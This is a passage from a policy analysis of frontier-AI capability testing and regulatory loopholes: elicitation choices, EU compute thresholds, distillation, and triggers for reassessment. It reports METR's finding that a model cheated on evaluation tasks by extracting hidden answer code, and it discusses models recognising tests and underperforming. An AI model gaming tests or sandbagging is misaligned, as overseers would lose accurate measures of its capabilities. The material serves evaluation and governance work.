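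McFadyen and colleagues found that how much extra attempts help depends heavily on the test. They compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. With ten attempts, the share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newest models did worse.

Feedback also made a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25 points when the researchers told it whether it was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Even without feedback, they gave the model credit if any of its answers was correct. Counting only its first or last answer lowered the scores on most tests, so a user who can't recognise the correct answer would get less from the model than its headline score suggests.

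The number of attempts a test should allow depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimated that gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't, because each failure might raise an alarm.

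A developer that considers only the stealthy intruder can honestly decide to give the model one attempt. It could also choose that attacker because one attempt gives the lower score. Reporting the success rate for one, ten and a hundred attempts would let readers apply their own assumptions.

### Refusals, fine-tuning and the version tested

A model that refuses to answer test questions can score zero even if it knows the answers. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. Human experts scored about 20 per cent. After OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final version to find the model's worst-case ability, that version scored higher than the experts.

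An honest tester can miss refusals if a program marks them all as wrong answers and nobody reads the transcripts. Somebody may also notice the refusals and leave them in the score because the lower result is convenient. Outsiders need the transcripts, or at least the number of refusals, to tell which happened. Developers can usually avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only version of the model.

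Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. In biology, Wallace and colleagues found substantial improvements on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. In hacking, the small change in scores was within the margin of error. Overall, the fine-tuned model remained weaker than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field.

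This is much better evidence of limited ability than a low score from the released version would have been, but it doesn't prove that the model can't do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's maximum performance, because their training dataset was fairly small and their tools were basic.

A developer may have good reasons not to fine-tune a model for a dangerous task. The work requires scarce specialists, and it produces a more dangerous model that the company then has to protect. If customers can't fine-tune the model either, skipping this step may be reasonable as long as nobody steals the model. Skipping it is harder to defend when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or plans to let anyone download the model. Outsiders without access to the model's internals can't run the missing test themselves.

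The choice of version matters because training often continues during testing. AISI received two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. An accurate report on the earlier version could still have understated the later version's capabilities.

A team that needs several weeks for its tests may have to start before the final version of the model exists. It can correct for this by repeating the most important tests on the final version. A developer has an incentive to skip the repeat if an early version scored just below a threshold, since further training is likely to raise the score. If developers published the date and identity of each version they tested, outsiders could spot a skipped repeat more easily than they could check most other testing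 choices, but they still wouldn't know why the developer skipped it.

### Scoring a model that cheats

The way testers score cheating can change a result more than any of these choices. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks meant to find the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

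METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval was 13 to 11,400 hours.

A model that gets the answer through a loophole hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success gives it too much credit. But counting it as a failure may also be wrong, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no loophole. Finding the loophole also takes some of the skills that a test of hacking ability is meant to measure.

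The choice also affects how the model ranks against its competitors. Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would be far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It therefore concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement.

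METR also believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. A developer that wanted a low score could therefore leave loopholes in its tests and count every use of them as a failure, as METR's standard rule does. Careless test design would have the same effect. Readers know how much the rule affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score only because METR published all three results.

### When a low score can rule out danger

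A low score is reassuring only if it shows that the model's ability is unlikely to exceed a given level. A test with few tasks may not show this, because chance can affect the score too much. If a model solves 12 of 30 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 58 per cent, so its true success rate could still be 50 per cent. For the whole interval to fall below 50 per cent, the model would have to solve no more than nine of the 30. If it solved 40 of 100 tasks, the upper end of the interval would be just below 50 per cent.

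Adding tasks to a test reduces the effect of luck but not of weak elicitation. If every attempt had too small a token budget, a larger test would still underestimate the model's capability, with less random error.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, divides the task of setting an upper bound on risk into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds test tasks that resemble the harmful activity, elicits the model's best performance on them and estimates the real danger from the result. The conclusion can be wrong if any step fails.

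In the elicitation step for misuse by people, the developer hires a red team to play the attackers and has to show that the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled, and both groups can read the same published research. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, lone terrorists probably can't either.

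This argument holds only for a limited time. People keep inventing better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods, and no red team can match the whole research community. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if necessary, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A safety margin can allow for weak elicitation as well as for chance. Davidson and colleagues suggested one in 2023 because later techniques might raise a model's ability. The weaker the testing, the larger the margin has to be. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent and a team stops at 10 million tokens, although a likely attacker could use 80 million, which is three doublings more. If each doubling adds 5 points, close to the rate in AISI's warning, the team should treat 35 per cent on its own test as 50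 per cent for the attacker. With 30 tasks, the team could rule out 35 per cent only if the model solved no more than five. A developer that ignored the margin could report 12 out of 30 as comfortably below the threshold.

Weak testing lowers a model's score but leaves the threshold unchanged, which gives developers an incentive to test lightly. A rule that required a larger safety margin for weaker testing would reduce this incentive. A developer could still save effort, but it would have to apply safeguards at a lower score.

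The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this problem. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Their elicitation must also match how the developer expects customers to use the model, including the tools and scaffolding. Measure 4.1 requires the developer's safety margin to account for possible under-elicitation.

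Under the Code, testing teams should also have enough time and computing power. The Code gives 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations. Teams need engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. The developer must tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model and supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

These requirements would rule out the crudest kinds of light testing, but they leave the developer a lot of discretion. The Code sets no token budget, number of attempts or size of margin, and the developer decides which attackers are relevant. Five samples may also miss a serious problem. If the model refused in 10 per cent of its attempts, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of the five samples contained a refusal. The AI Office can ask for more samples, though it would need a reason to suspect the first five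 were misleading.

Models can also recognise tests and underperform without being told to. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, although this doesn't show that it did badly on purpose. To detect underperformance, Redwood suggests looking for scores below the trend of earlier models, or for failures on tasks that should be easy. Redwood was also reassured by its view that models at the time could barely reason about deceiving a tester, but that is much less reassuring now. Fine-tuning on similar tasks may remove the behaviour, but it might not work on a model that holds back on only a few important tasks. A developer near a threshold has little reason to investigate, because the work costs money and uncovering hidden ability would raise the model's score. The developer can also truthfully say that it never told the model to underperform. Outsiders would find hidden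 ability even harder to detect, since this can require access to the developer's internal systems.

### Does full elicitation overstate the risk?

Developers can object that a test designed to get the most out of a model measures its performance under conditions that will never occur in practice. Most criminals don't have a team of machine learning engineers, and nobody tells them after each attempt whether the answer was correct. A developer that acts on such a test may add safeguards that block legitimate users and do little for public safety.

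*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supports active elicitation, but points out that testers have no clear place to stop, because there will always be another way to improve a model's performance. One possible rule is to put in more effort than an attacker would. The paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of resources that could improve safety elsewhere.

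The objection is right that testers shouldn't aim for a model's absolute maximum capability, but neither Redwood's argument nor the Code requires that. Both compare the testers with the people who might plausibly misuse the model, so testing doesn't need a billion-dollar effort if only amateurs are a concern. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss also show that strong elicitation doesn't automatically put a model over a threshold.

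Attackers' resources also change after the test. AISI expects larger token budgets to become affordable as the price of each token falls, so a test budget that looks extravagant at launch may be realistic a year later. And a capability test measures what a model can do before safeguards reduce the danger. A developer counts its safeguards twice if it lowers the score because it expects them to work, then cites them again when it assesses the remaining risk.

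A developer that thinks a test is unrealistic can publish results for several levels of effort. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this because scores at high budgets show what a well-funded group could do, while scores at low budgets are more informative about people with few resources. The developer can then argue that only the low-budget score matters, and a regulator can disagree. If the developer never ran the high-budget test, neither of them knows how much the two scores differ.

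The objection that a test is unrealistic is stronger against a capability cap than against a threshold that triggers safeguards. A developer whose model crosses a threshold because of an unrealistic test has to pay for safeguards it may not have needed. Under a cap, the same test could keep a useful model off the market even though nobody outside a laboratory could reproduce the result. A government that imposed a cap would therefore have to specify how much elicitation to use in testing, and developers would have a strong reason to argue for less.

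## Can training be divided so that no model crosses a compute line?

Compute thresholds apply to one model at a time, so a developer might hope to stay below a threshold by splitting training across several models, companies or data centres. Most such splits fail under the EU's rules, which add the parts together. The main exception is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total.

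Developers also have good commercial reasons to distil models, since a small student model costs much less to run than its teacher. A compute total below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that the developer was trying to avoid regulation.

### What counts towards one model's compute

According to one of the AI Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles), cumulative training compute covers activities meant to improve the model before release. These include pre-training (the long first run on a very large collection of data), fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model).

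The European Commission gave more detailed rules in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table lists the main cases.

| Activity | Counts towards the model? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that changes the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
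| Training that produced weights the provider later merged or reused | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers during training | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. It also has to add together the compute used to train any models it merges. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are both below the EU threshold, but merging their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produces a model with at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

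The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This is a good reason to exclude text that strangers generated and posted online, but a weaker one for text that the provider generated and published itself. The wording appears to cover both. A provider that published its own synthetic data to use the exemption would also be giving that data to its competitors, which is probably enough to deter most providers. The Commission gives no reason in the annex for excluding the training of a teacher model.

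An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), had no exemption for public synthetic data. The AI Office did acknowledge the main practical objection to counting synthetic data, which is that a provider that buys a dataset, or generates one with another company's model, may not know how many samples were discarded. The draft therefore allowed reasonable estimates. The objection carries little weight when a developer uses its own teacher model, because the developer can record every token the model generates.

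### A worked example of distillation

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 300 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 15 trillion tokens. For some large models, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6PD

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The teacher therefore takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold of 10^25. A student with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, takes 6.3 × 10^24.

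Now suppose that the teacher wrote 5 trillion of the student's tokens as private text. Generating a token takes about 2P FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train on one, because the model predicts the token without adjusting its weights. The teacher's text adds 2 × 300 billion × 5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the student's total to 9.3 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

| How the developer trains the student | Compute counted (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
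|---|---|---|
| Without private synthetic data | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| With 5 trillion private tokens from the teacher | 9.3 × 10^24 | No |
| As above, after discarding another 5 trillion | 1.23 × 10^25 | Yes |
| With the teacher's predictions for all 15 trillion tokens | 1.53 × 10^25 | Yes |

The last row describes an older form of distillation, in which the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The teacher has to process the student's whole dataset, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The annex doesn't mention this case, but the compute would probably count because it contributes to the student's capabilities.

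The rule on discarded samples limits how selective the developer can be. The teacher can generate about 6.2 trillion tokens for the student before the student reaches the threshold, so a developer that wants to keep 5 trillion must keep at least four out of every five. If it kept only one in ten, as in the Commission's example of 100 samples, generating the text would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than it took to train the teacher.

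The Commission lets providers use any method of estimation, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. If the developer reports 9.3 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.5 × 10^24 to 1.21 × 10^25, so the student could be above the threshold even though the estimate complied with the guidelines. The whole margin fits under the threshold only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24. The AI Office's draft had presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

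An honest developer can easily be wrong by this much before training ends. If it estimates compute from the number of chips and the hours they run, it must also estimate what share of their maximum speed it will achieve. If it expects 40 per cent but gets 50, an estimate of 9.3 × 10^24 should have been 1.16 × 10^25.

A provider must use its best estimate, not the lowest number it could defend within the margin, and must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. It must also keep monitoring its compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold. But a provider whose estimate stays below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the calculation normally stays in its own files.

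### Are the teacher and the student one model?

The guidelines define a model broadly, which makes the status of a distilled student less certain than the annex suggests. Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider later develops from that run is part of the same model, even after release. The same paragraph lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

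On one reading, a student is a later development of its teacher. The two would then count as a single model that had already crossed the threshold, and the provider's duties would extend to the student regardless of how much compute its own training used. On the other reading, the student in the example is a new model because it had its own large pre-training run, and only its 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP counts.

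The second reading seems better for this student. The Commission describes a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data, and 15 trillion tokens is as much data as the teacher had. Under the first reading, excluding the teacher's training would also serve little purpose unless the teacher belonged to another company. If the developer instead made the student by cutting parameters out of the teacher, it would be reusing weights and would have to count the compute that produced them.

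DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) tells providers to include the original model's compute when they assess a distilled or quantised version. (A quantised model is a compressed copy that stores its weights less precisely.) This advice concerns a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. It makes sense for quantised copies, which have the original model's weights, but for distilled models it conflicts with the annex. For the lower threshold, the annex counts only compute that directly updates a model's weights, and for the higher one it explicitly leaves out the compute used to train the original model.

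Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) gives more support to treating teacher and student as one model. It compares the final text with the draft and concludes that later development by the original provider never creates a new model. That leaves open whether training a student from random weights counts as developing the teacher.

A developer that relies on the exclusion also risks a change in the rules. The Commission has warned that the list of excluded compute may change with the technology, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

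### How much compute can these techniques save?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can give a developer more capability for the same training compute. The paper was written before the Commission published its guidelines, so the table adds how the guidelines now treat each technique.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment in the EU |
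|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | 15% more compute gives a detectable general improvement | Counts if the provider does it |
| Reusing a model as a teacher | Up to 10 times less compute | Teacher's training doesn't count; private generated data does |
| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | 20–76% less compute | Both stages count |
| Using more compute for each answer | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Doesn't count |

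The estimate for fine-tuning comes from a published formula that relates training compute to a model's prediction error. Pistillo and Villalobos calculated that 14.4 per cent more compute would reduce the error by 2 per cent, roughly the smallest change they could distinguish from chance. They recommended that US regulators count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, which would exempt most developers, since fine-tuning usually takes far less.

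However, the formula describes general training, and fine-tuning can have much larger effects on particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. A 15 per cent rule could therefore miss fine-tuning that made a model much better at hacking but little better at anything else.

The tenfold saving from reuse is an upper estimate based on mixed evidence. One example is Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. Some other examples show only that a distilled model was smaller than the model it learned from, not that it was equally capable. In one direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

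If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, the student in the worked example, trained with 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would perform like an ordinary model trained with 2.3 × 10^25. If it cut compute by a factor of ten, the equivalent would be 9.3 × 10^25, which is hard to believe because the student learned partly from a teacher that used less than that. In both cases, the student would perform like a model above the threshold.

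Pistillo and Villalobos also considered a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. They thought the success of this approach would depend on whether regulators checked for unreleased models. EU law is unclear on whether such a teacher is covered. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. But the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it internally for work that is essential to a product. Under a recital that the AI Office quoted in its draft, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Generating a third of a commercial model's training data might well count as essential work, though the guidelines don't discuss this case.

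Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two remedies for distillation. Regulators could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or they could divide the threshold by the estimated compute saving, which would lower it to 10^24 FLOP for distilled models in the EU. Both would cover the student in the example. The first is better because it doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate, but regulators would need to know which teacher the developer had used. The second would also cover students that had learned very little from their teachers.

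Expanding a model means adding untrained parameters to a trained one and then continuing to train it. The EU count still includes the compute used to train the original model, because the expanded model reuses its weights. But expansion may take less compute in total than training from scratch. If it halved the compute, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch would take 7.5 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold. Much of the evidence for such savings comes from models such as BERT-Base and GPT-2 Medium, which are tiny by current standards.

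Using more compute for each answer is the technique that training thresholds capture least well. Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that developers would use it to avoid regulation, because it makes every answer more expensive. Their objection is weaker now that leading models routinely reason at length before answering. A provider can also pass the cost on to its customers, who choose how much to spend on a difficult task.

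These figures are too rough for setting a corrected threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure compute savings. Multiplying the savings together would also be wrong, because a model that has already gained from one technique may gain less from another.

### When another company continues the training

The EU applies a more lenient rule to companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present, and it wanted to avoid burdening the many firms that fine-tune models for their own use.

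The one-third rule leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.15 × 10^25, is over the threshold. But the first company never crossed it, and the second isn't a provider because it added only 28 per cent of the original compute.

The AI Office's draft covered this case by giving a modifier the duties for systemic risk if the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or should have known, the original model's compute. The final guidelines don't contain that rule. The Commission could still act, because the threshold of a third of the original compute is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. DLA Piper reports seeing fine-tuning materially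 change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute.

A modifier gains nothing by avoiding information about the original model's training compute, because a modifier that doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it faces a much stricter test. If the original model isn't classified as having systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider once it uses a third of 10^23 FLOP.

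A developer can't use the one-third rule by hiring another firm to finish its model. Work done on the provider's behalf belongs to the same lifecycle, so all the compute counts toward the model's total. The Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who made a modification.

### The rules in California and New York

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and any other material modification the developer later makes to its model. As under the EU rules, a developer therefore can't stay below the line by dividing one model's training into stages. But the statute doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, and California has no equivalent of the Commission's annex, so it is unclear whether generating private data for a student model counts as part of the student's training run.

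The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost of making the distilled model exceeded $5 million. The 2026 rewrite largely follows California's definition instead.

An unreleased teacher model would be harder to exploit in California than in the EU. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not it plans to sell the model. If the company is large enough that it must publish a framework, the framework must also cover catastrophic risks from using such models internally. A student model below 10^26 operations would still avoid the requirements for releasing a frontier model. In the worked example, neither the teacher nor the student would reach the US threshold.

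### One training run, several companies or sites

A model trained in a single run across several data centres still counts as one model in law. The Commission's hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time, maximum speed and average utilisation, regardless of where the chips are. Large developers use several sites for ordinary engineering reasons, as Google did when it trained its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023.

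Dividing the run among organisations doesn't keep the model below the line either. If members of a consortium develop a model together, the Commission will usually treat the coordinator, or otherwise the consortium itself, as the provider. That provider would have to notify the Commission of the combined total. A group that failed to do so would be breaking the law, but outsiders might not be able to see the whole run.

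Banking regulators call a similar problem structuring. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. Congress made this a crime even if the money is legitimate. The AI Act has no comparable offence for planning training to stay below a threshold, and one would be hard to write because developers have many good reasons to train smaller models.

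Banks also have to add up a customer's same-day cash transactions and report suspicious patterns. A cloud company could do something similar with its customers' computing. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 instructed the US Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud companies. In January 2024, the department proposed requiring these companies to report foreign customers who train large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

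Reporting by cloud companies would work best for a developer that rents all its computing power from one supplier. If it used several, each would see only part of the run, and an authority would have to combine their reports. The largest developers also own data centres, and no supplier could report on training there. For these companies, regulators would need access to internal records or to staff willing to talk.

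A leading developer seems unlikely to secretly divide a training run to avoid the EU's duties, because many employees would know about it and the company would risk a fine and the withdrawal of its model. Distilling a student model that stays below the threshold is lawful under the current guidelines, and it also gives the company a cheaper product.

### Can the EU regulate a capable model below the threshold?

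The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption, which is the best answer to all these loopholes. If a student model matched the most advanced models, its provider would have the full duties from the moment the student reached that level, however little compute its training took.

The notification rule is narrower than the classification rule. According to the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model exceeds the compute threshold or results from a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider of a powerful student model below the threshold could therefore have all the other duties without having to notify the Commission. In practice, the provider may be the only one who knows that those duties apply.

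The Commission can also designate such a model. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The weakness of designation is that the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, so a model may have been on sale for months before they apply. A provider that exceeds the compute threshold and fails to notify the Commission is in a worse position, because its duties date from the crossing and the Commission can fine it for the omission.

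The AI Office is the most obvious body to notice a capable student model. It can ask a provider for technical documentation, which must describe the model's architecture, training process and computing resources. An official who knows the number of parameters and training tokens could check a claimed compute total against 6PD in a few minutes. The amount of discarded synthetic data would be much harder to check, because it can't be determined from the finished model. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model has systemic risk, so an open student model below the threshold might not have any.

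The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes this approach in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which summarises an AI Office document on enforcement. The discussions should help with established developers that already have a regulated teacher model, since an official can ask which smaller models they trained from it. A company that believes it is below every threshold has less reason to start such a discussion.

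The EU's scientific panel and other outsiders could recognise a student that matched the leading models on public benchmarks, and its provider would probably advertise this. They would find it harder to notice a student with ordinary general scores that had learned one dangerous skill from its teacher. Someone would have to test it for that skill, and a provider that considers the model unregulated may never have done so.

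The US states have no similar way to cover a capable model below their threshold. California's yearly review concerns the state's definitions, not individual models.

The EU threshold may change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 and gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page also describes the threshold as under review.

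A higher threshold would exempt many models that are no longer near the frontier, so the Commission would not have to decide hundreds of cases about them. It would also increase the number of capable models that the Commission could regulate only by assessing what they can do. If the threshold rose to, say, 10^26 FLOP, both the teacher and the student in the worked example would be below it, and the developer would not need to divide the training.

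## Can a stronger model be released without a full new assessment?

A developer can often release a stronger model without a full new assessment. Most rules require a new assessment only if the model differs enough from an earlier version, and they usually let the developer decide how much is enough. A developer that improves its model in small steps could therefore cross a capability threshold between full assessments. Such a model may be fully regulated, unlike a student model distilled to stay below the EU's compute threshold, but its developer can still save money by testing it less often.

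### What makes a release new

A rule can require an assessment when training compute or test scores jump, or when a developer launches a new product, gives more people access to an existing one, or loosens its safeguards. Each trigger misses some cases. For example, a compute trigger doesn't cover a model that improves through better software tools, and a trigger based on product names would let a developer avoid an assessment by selling a much stronger model as an update.

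A provider can't avoid its EU duties by renaming a model, because the European Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as one model. But this means that an update to a model already on the market is apparently not a new "placing on the market", which the AI Act defines as making a model available for the first time. The Code of Practice's requirement for a full assessment before release would then not apply to updates, so a different clause has to cover them.

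That clause, Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code, requires a new assessment if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools or more compute for each answer could do this. If the provider made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. The provider judges whether the change is material, but it must compare the model with the one in its last report, so small changes made since then should be counted together.

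The Code also requires a provider to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model qualifies for the exemption described below. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training.

California's SB 53 requires a public report with each new frontier model, including a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The statute doesn't define that phrase.

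### How the companies' triggers changed

The first safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used numerical thresholds for when to test models, based on growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

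| Company | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, or three months (six from 2024) | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" model (2026) |
| OpenAI | More than 2 times the effective compute | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material increase in performance (2025) |

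Anthropic's 2024 policy explicitly accounted for small steps by measuring the increase from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, not from the last release. If each of five releases after that model used 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth would use about 5 times (1.5^4) as much as the assessed model and trigger a new assessment. If the policy had compared each release only with its predecessor, none of the five would have triggered one.

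OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists examples of releases that need an assessment, including every frontier model the company plans to sell and significant changes to an existing model's deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Incremental updates and distilled models are listed only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Read literally, this example leaves out an update that OpenAI expected to bring a large improvement, but the general test in the table would still cover it if the model might reach a threshold.

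According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one it has already judged below "High" ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. OpenAI would need at least a quick test to know whether it has. In unclear cases, the company leaders on its Safety Advisory Group decide whether the framework applies.

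OpenAI had a good reason to rely less on compute. It explained in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so a compute trigger would miss many improvements. But a regulator can check a compute count more easily than a company's judgment of what is plausible or significant.

A company can also remove a trigger by no longer tracking an ability. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. A model that became much more persuasive, but no better at anything the framework still tracks, would not cross any of its thresholds.

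### The EU exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a provider skip some work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The earlier model, called a safe reference model, must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the provider developed it. Finally, the provider must have no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

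The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm.
2. Its scores on light benchmarks, both for general ability and for the risk in question, are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

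The second condition has an exception. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but the Code doesn't define "minor".

The exemption is valuable because a provider that meets these conditions doesn't have to hire independent external evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update. It must still send the AI Office a report explaining why the model meets the conditions. METR (2025) included a section on the exemption in its template for companies preparing a safety framework under the Code.

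### Could five small steps add up?

Suppose a reference model scores 60 per cent on a hacking benchmark. Its provider then releases five models, each scoring two points higher than the last, and treats any increase of up to three points over the reference as minor. If each release becomes the reference for the next, every increase counts as minor, even though the fifth model scores 70 per cent. If the original model remains the reference, the second release is already four points above it and exceeds the limit.

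| Release | Score | Gap from a fixed reference | External evaluation? | Gap from a moving reference | External evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 2 | No | 2 | No |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | Yes | 2 | No |
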